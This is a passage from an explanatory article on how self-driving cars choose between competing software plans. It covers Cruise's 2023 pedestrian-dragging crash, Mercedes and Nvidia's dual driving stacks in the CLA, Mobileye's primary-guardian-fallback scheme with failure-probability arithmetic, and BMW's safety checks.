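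4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot and looked for one further ahead.

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

The software had lost track of what the object was, but the subsystem still allowed for a possible person, as it did for anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object. However, it got the woman's position wrong. Exponent names this as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. The taxi would probably have stayed still without either one of these errors. The subsystem would have chosen an emergency stop if it had located the woman correctly, and the pullover would already have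 been complete if the edge of the lane had been in the right position.

Other parts of the car had signs that something was wrong, but these did not change the choice of manoeuvre. The anti-lock brakes activated when a front wheel ran over the pedestrian. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the taxi's final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

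### The check that ended the movement

A check on the wheel-speed sensors stopped the taxi. The woman's legs were obstructing the left rear wheel, so it turned differently from the others. The difference built up until, 5.8 seconds after impact, the software classified the car as unable to drive normally. It then took another three seconds to stop the car. According to Koopman, the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, five times as far.

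The collision logic played no part in stopping the car. It had classified the event as a side impact, and the car was pulling over as designed. The wheel-speed check was designed to detect faulty equipment, and it helped only because the woman's body affected one wheel enough to resemble a fault. It might not have triggered if she had been trapped clear of the wheels.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without advice from Cruise's remote staff. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One later recalled seeing her thrown onto the front of the car and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, the staff might have had time to intervene. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

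This is a strong objection to how Cruise applied its rule, but not to the distinction between frontal and side impacts. A car's information about its surroundings is least reliable in the seconds after a crash, and a person lying against the bumper is especially hard for roof-mounted sensors to detect. In those conditions a car needs the option to wait, as well as the options to pull over or stop for good.

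### The recall and the missing seconds

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to update their collision detection subsystem. Cruise said the update would have kept the taxi still on 2 October. It did not explain in the recall filing how the new software locates a person it can barely detect, so it is hard to judge whether the remedy covers similar crashes or mainly this one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, cites the recall and notes that Cruise had by then gone out of business.

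The people responsible for the car also learned of the subsystem's choice late. The taxi automatically sent Cruise a 3-second video and then a 14-second one, both of which included the collision but not the pullover. A 45-second recording that included the pullover became available at 2:14 the next morning, but the system did not notify employees until 6:28. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath.

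More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it in the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later, partly because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that employees had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The firm found no proof of deliberate deception and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not interview the regulators. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and apologised.

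### What a good safety record could not reveal

Before the crash, an overseer would have learned little about this danger from Cruise's driving record. Cruise estimated afterwards that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5 and 39 percent.

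The danger is still not negligible for a large fleet. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year, would have a collision of this kind between once every four months and once every three and a half years.

Reading the rule would not have been enough either, because the rule looks sensible. An overseer would have had to ask how the car finds out where a person is after hitting them, and test the answer with people in awkward positions. Cruise did something like this after the crash, in a review that took about three weeks, when it searched old driving data and simulated comparable situations. It could have simulated a person lying in front of the car before it launched the service. Federal guidance already listed behaviour after a crash among its 12 topics.

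In fairness to Cruise, this test is much easier to think of in hindsight. Koopman notes that employees described the sequence of events as unrealistic even after it had happened. But a test would only have needed to place a person low in front of the bumper, without reproducing the Nissan or the exact fall.

### Waiting at the wrong moment

The two conflicts in Tempe were visible in the design. Uber had settled one by delaying its own software's braking and the other by switching off Volvo's. An overseer could have predicted the consequences from the written rules, without road data. In San Francisco, an overseer would probably have approved the written rule, and only a test of its input would have exposed the problem.

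Uber's delay was also too long, and Cruise's was too short. Uber's car held back for a full second while travelling at about 19 metres a second, which used up most of the distance it had left. Cruise's taxi waited only a twentieth of a second while standing still, when a longer wait would have done little harm beyond blocking a lane. Before a collision, a designer has to weigh the harm of needless braking against the harm of braking too late. After a collision, when the car has stopped and a person is unaccounted for, moving could do far more harm than staying put, except in a few situations such as a fire or a stop on a railway crossing.

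In both cars, the software also reduced uncertain evidence to a single label before the arbiter used it. Uber's system discarded the woman's past positions each time it relabelled her. Cruise's system had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost her during the crash, and then based its response on the last position it had for an object. Labels make rules easier to write, but they leave out how uncertain the evidence is. Suppose Cruise's sensor data had supported a side impact with 60 percent probability and a frontal one with 40 percent. "Side impact" would have been the best single label, and the car would have pulled over under the rule, even though a 40 percent chance that someone was under it would have been more than enough reason to stay still.

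## Mercedes and Nvidia: a learned and a classical driving stack in one car

Mercedes-Benz and the chip company Nvidia run two driving stacks at once in the CLA, Mercedes's entry-level car, and use an arbiter to choose between them. A driving stack is the software that turns sensor readings into a plan for the car's movement. One of the CLA's stacks is a neural network that learned from human driving, and the other is classical software whose rules were written by programmers. By contrast, Uber's test car in Tempe had no arbiter between the two systems that could command its brakes, so one of them stayed off.

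Mercedes calls the resulting product MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. It follows a navigation route through city traffic, handling lane changes, turns and traffic lights, while the driver supervises.

### What goes into each stack and what comes out

The learned stack is end-to-end. A single network takes in raw sensor readings and the navigation route and produces a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point, according to VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, a summary of one of Nvidia's videos. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described Alpamayo, the company's driving model, as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". The difference between producing a trajectory and producing actuation commands matters to an arbiter, which can check a trajectory several seconds ahead but can tell much less from a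 single steering or braking command.

Nvidia describes the classical stack as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", which suggests that this stack identifies the objects around the car without relying on the network. In its announcement of the CLA's software, Nvidia assigns "core driving" to the learned stack, while the classical one adds redundancy and guardrails. These roles are close to those of the advanced and backup controllers in a Simplex system.

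The two stacks share much of their hardware. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* lists ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which all send raw data to one computer. The car has no lidar, the laser sensor that Cruise's taxis carried. Both stacks run on a single Nvidia chip, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). Mercedes does not say which sensors feed which stack.

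### Three descriptions of the evaluator

Huang calls the arbiter a "policy and safety evaluator". Nvidia has not published its rule, and public descriptions of how the company chooses between the stacks differ:

- **Confidence.** Huang said the evaluator goes back to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" in circumstances where confidence is low, TechInformed reports.
- **Best score.** In the summary of Nvidia's video, both stacks propose trajectories and a final module picks the one that best satisfies safety and comfort constraints. Sarah Tariq, an Nvidia vice president, said this is usually the learned stack's.
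- **Safety filter.** Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director at Nvidia, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack checks the learned stack's trajectories and filters out unsafe ones. He was discussing cars that can drive without supervision and did not mention the CLA.

These rules would often produce the same result, but they differ in some important cases.

| Situation | Confidence | Best score | Safety filter |
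|---|---|---|---|
| The network is confident, but its plan is unsafe | Learned plan | Classical plan | Classical plan |
| The network is unsure, but its plan is safe and smoother | Classical plan | Learned plan | Learned plan |
| The network is confident and its plan is safe, but the classical plan scores slightly higher | Learned plan | Classical plan | Learned plan |

The first row is the most worrying, because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. A switch that relied on the network's confidence alone would also violate Wan and colleagues' conditions for certifying a safety gate. The real evaluator may well combine all three methods. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Huang listed the evaluator and the classical software as separate parts, whereas Herrtwich describes the classical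 stack as doing the checking itself.

Herrtwich said Nvidia was "assuming 98 per cent" and filtering "perhaps 2 per cent", and he expected the filtered share to fall to 0.2 percent within a few versions. The 2 percent figure is an assumption, not a measurement from cars on sale, and it is hard to interpret. If it refers to trajectories and the network produced ten a second, there would be one rejection every five seconds on average, but if it refers to whole traffic situations, rejections could be rare. As with a retrained Simplex controller, a falling rate would not by itself show that the network had become safer.

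Neither company has published the evaluator's thresholds or how often the classical stack takes over in the CLA. They also haven't said whether the car, after a rejection, tries another learned trajectory or follows one from the classical stack. Nvidia lists a "scenario data recorder" among the components of its safety software but does not say whether the recorder keeps rejected plans. A record of those plans would be the easiest way for engineers to find hidden conflicts between the stacks.

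The companies also have not said whether the car tells the driver about a handover. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE* (2026), a press factsheet, reminds drivers that they remain responsible but does not mention that the car has two stacks. Warning the driver of every rejection might do more harm than good, because if a warning came every five seconds, drivers would soon ignore it, as F-16 pilots ignored their early warning systems. It would be more useful to notify drivers only when the classical stack takes over for longer, because this would show them which situations the learned stack handles badly.

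### The system at the end of 2026

MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO is a Level 2 system on the industry's standard scale, so the driver must always supervise it. At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising under certain conditions, and a Level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area. Nvidia often uses the term "Level 2++", but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it is not part of the standard. Mercedes had earlier offered a Level 3 system in California and Nevada, limited to 40 mph. According to WardsAuto, the company turned to Level 2 after reassessing American regulation and what customers would value.

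The launch was delayed. In January, Huang expected the car to reach the United States in the first quarter of 2026 and Europe in the second. In November, *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* (Rivers, 2026) reported that customers in California would get access late in the year, with a wider launch in early 2027. Mercedes itself gives the first half of 2027 as the launch date for both the United States and Germany. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were due to get early access at the end of 2026. Chinese customers already had a system with the same name, but Mercedes developed it with the Chinese company Momenta, so its record is not evidence about Nvidia's two stacks.

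No regulator appears to have published findings on how the CLA chooses between its stacks. Nvidia reports that its driving software passed an assessment by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Nvidia's short account does not describe any test of the evaluator.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 out of 49 models. The rating covers crash protection, emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. But Euro NCAP bases the award on standard equipment, and German customers can't order MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO until 2027. The award is therefore good evidence about the car's emergency braking, which Nvidia counts among its rule-based functions, but not about the learned stack's city driving or the evaluator.

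La Rocco's test ride through central Berlin in October 2026 provides a little more evidence. Lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks did not force the driver to intervene, but on one right turn the car moved off too briskly and a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. A passenger can't tell from this whether the evaluator approved a bad learned plan or the classical stack produced the plan itself, and the two faults would need different repairs.

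### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has published a rule for this kind of choice. It starts from majority voting. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each indicate whether to brake, the car can do what at least two of them indicate. But three systems may each give a different position for the lane, which leaves no majority.

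In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz therefore give the three systems different jobs. The primary proposes a plan, the guardian checks whether that plan is valid, and the fallback proposes its own plan. The car follows the primary's plan if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's plan otherwise. Mobileye notes that for a simple choice, such as whether to brake, this gives the same result as a majority vote.

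Suppose each part fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The car then follows a bad plan in three cases:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its plan. The probability is ε².
2. The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its plan and the fallback is wrong. The probability is (1 − ε)ε².
3. The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects its plan, but the fallback is wrong too. The probability is again (1 − ε)ε².

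The total is

3ε² − 2ε³

so a failure needs at least two faulty parts. If each part fails once in 10,000 hours, the car follows a bad plan in about 3 of every 100 million hours, or once in 33 million. This would meet a demanding standard. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put the rate that self-driving cars must demonstrate at around one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours, which is more than any test fleet can drive. Testing three parts to one failure in 10,000 hours is far more practical.

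The calculation is wrong if one cause can make two parts fail at the same time. For example, low sun might blind both the primary's camera and the guardian's. The table adds a shared cause of this kind that occurs once in a million hours.

| Failure rate of each part | Independent failures only | With the shared cause |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1 million | 4 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million | 1.03 in 1 million |
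| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 10 billion | 1.0003 in 1 million |

In the middle row, the shared cause makes the total about 34 times higher. Making each part ten times more reliable barely lowers that total, because nearly all the failures come from the shared cause.

Testing the parts one at a time would not reveal it either. To be 95 percent confident that joint failures happen less than once in a million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years. Independence therefore has to come mainly from the design. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* proposes separate sensors that feed separate models of the car's surroundings.

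Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue for training a separate system on each type of sensor. A single network that receives all the data tends to learn to use the easiest sensor first, perhaps the radar. If that sensor is wrong in only 1 in 1,000 cases, only those cases produce errors that the network could correct by learning to interpret the camera. In their simplified mathematical model, learning from the camera then takes about 1,000 times as long as it would with the camera alone. They don't show that real driving networks behave this way, and Mobileye competes with companies that train such networks.

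### Why a car might need both stacks

Learned driving is better suited to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Herrtwich gives the example of a ball rolling into the road, which may mean that a child is about to follow. He says Nvidia's older classical software always drives correctly but not always comfortably. As a checker, it receives trajectories that it would never have produced and only has to check whether they are safe. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane, the learned stack might propose passing it with two wheels over the centre line. The classical stack can check whether the gap is wide enough and whether anything is coming, without a general theory of when drivers do this.

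The classical stack can also correct bad habits that the network has copied. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network trained to predict human driving will favour the rolling stop. A programmer can write a rule that requires a full stop, and an outsider can read that rule.

*SafetyNet* (2021) provides experimental support for combining a learned planner with a rule-based check on each trajectory. The most common reasons for rejection included leaving the drivable surface, hitting another road user's predicted path, following too closely and steering too abruptly. In simulation, the check reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent. Collisions stayed close to zero even with less mature versions of the planner, which is encouraging for a company that expects to retrain its network often. However,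 a simulation can't include hazards its designers overlooked.

### Faults that affect both stacks

Glare, heavy rain or a dirty camera could mislead both of the CLA's stacks at once. Separate software helps with only some of these faults. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a second perception path that uses no neural network. It fits simple shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians, to clusters of sensor readings. This could catch a pedestrian whom a network failed to recognise, but not one missing from the sensor readings.

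According to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Mercedes's planned Level 4 version of the S-Class will have more protection against shared faults, including backup computers and lidar. In the CLA, the driver is the remaining safeguard. This is reasonable for a Level 2 system only if drivers pay attention, and the operator in Tempe did not.

Herrtwich's description raises another problem because the classical stack is both guardian and fallback. If it detects a barrier that isn't there, it may reject a good learned plan and then brake hard for the barrier. This single fault is enough to cause a failure, so if it happened once in 10,000 hours, the failure rate would be about 1 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 100 million. Missing a real pedestrian would do less damage, since the classical stack would still accept the learned stack's plan to stop. The arrangement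 therefore protects better against missed hazards than against false ones. A separate evaluator, as in Huang's list, could avoid this weakness if it had its own information.

### Switching halfway through

Switching between two safe plans can also be unsafe. Suppose the CLA is moving at 10 m/s when it reaches the van. The learned stack plans to pull out and return to the lane after four seconds, two seconds before an oncoming car arrives. The classical stack plans to stop behind the van. Either plan would be safe if followed from the start. But if the evaluator switches to the classical stack two seconds into the manoeuvre, and that stack brakes at 5 m/s², the car stops two seconds later beside the van, in the path of the oncoming car.

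Mobileye's theorem covers errors in a single choice, so it doesn't rule this out. The Black-Box Simplex rule replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so under that rule the evaluator would let the car finish passing the van unless the classical stack had a safe way back. Nvidia has not said whether its evaluator takes the current manoeuvre into account.

### Too cautious or too trusting

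The check in *SafetyNet* also increased passive driving by 29.5 percent. A car that hesitates too often annoys its driver and may surprise drivers behind it. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several such designs and identifies sensitivity to false alarms as a weakness of monitors that switch to a fallback planner. It also warns that a monitor with a single model of the surroundings catches only some of the main system's errors.

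BMW has published a different way to balance false alarms against missed hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Level 3 system, in which a main channel combines all the sensors and plans a comfortable drive. Separate safety checks each use a single sensor channel. The car switches to a safe fallback trajectory only if its current state breaks the constraints from at least two of those sensor channels.

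To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three independent channels each give a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 ordinary situations and miss 1 in 100 real hazards.

| Alarms needed to switch | False switches | Missed hazards |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 100 |

Requiring two alarms instead of one makes false switches about 1,000 times rarer, but the car misses about 300 times as many hazards. BMW's rule makes this trade-off explicit, so a regulator could question it. BMW's checks test the state the car is already in, whereas those in *SafetyNet* and in Herrtwich's account test the trajectory it is about to follow. BMW's constraints therefore have to leave enough margin for the fallback to work after the car has broken them.
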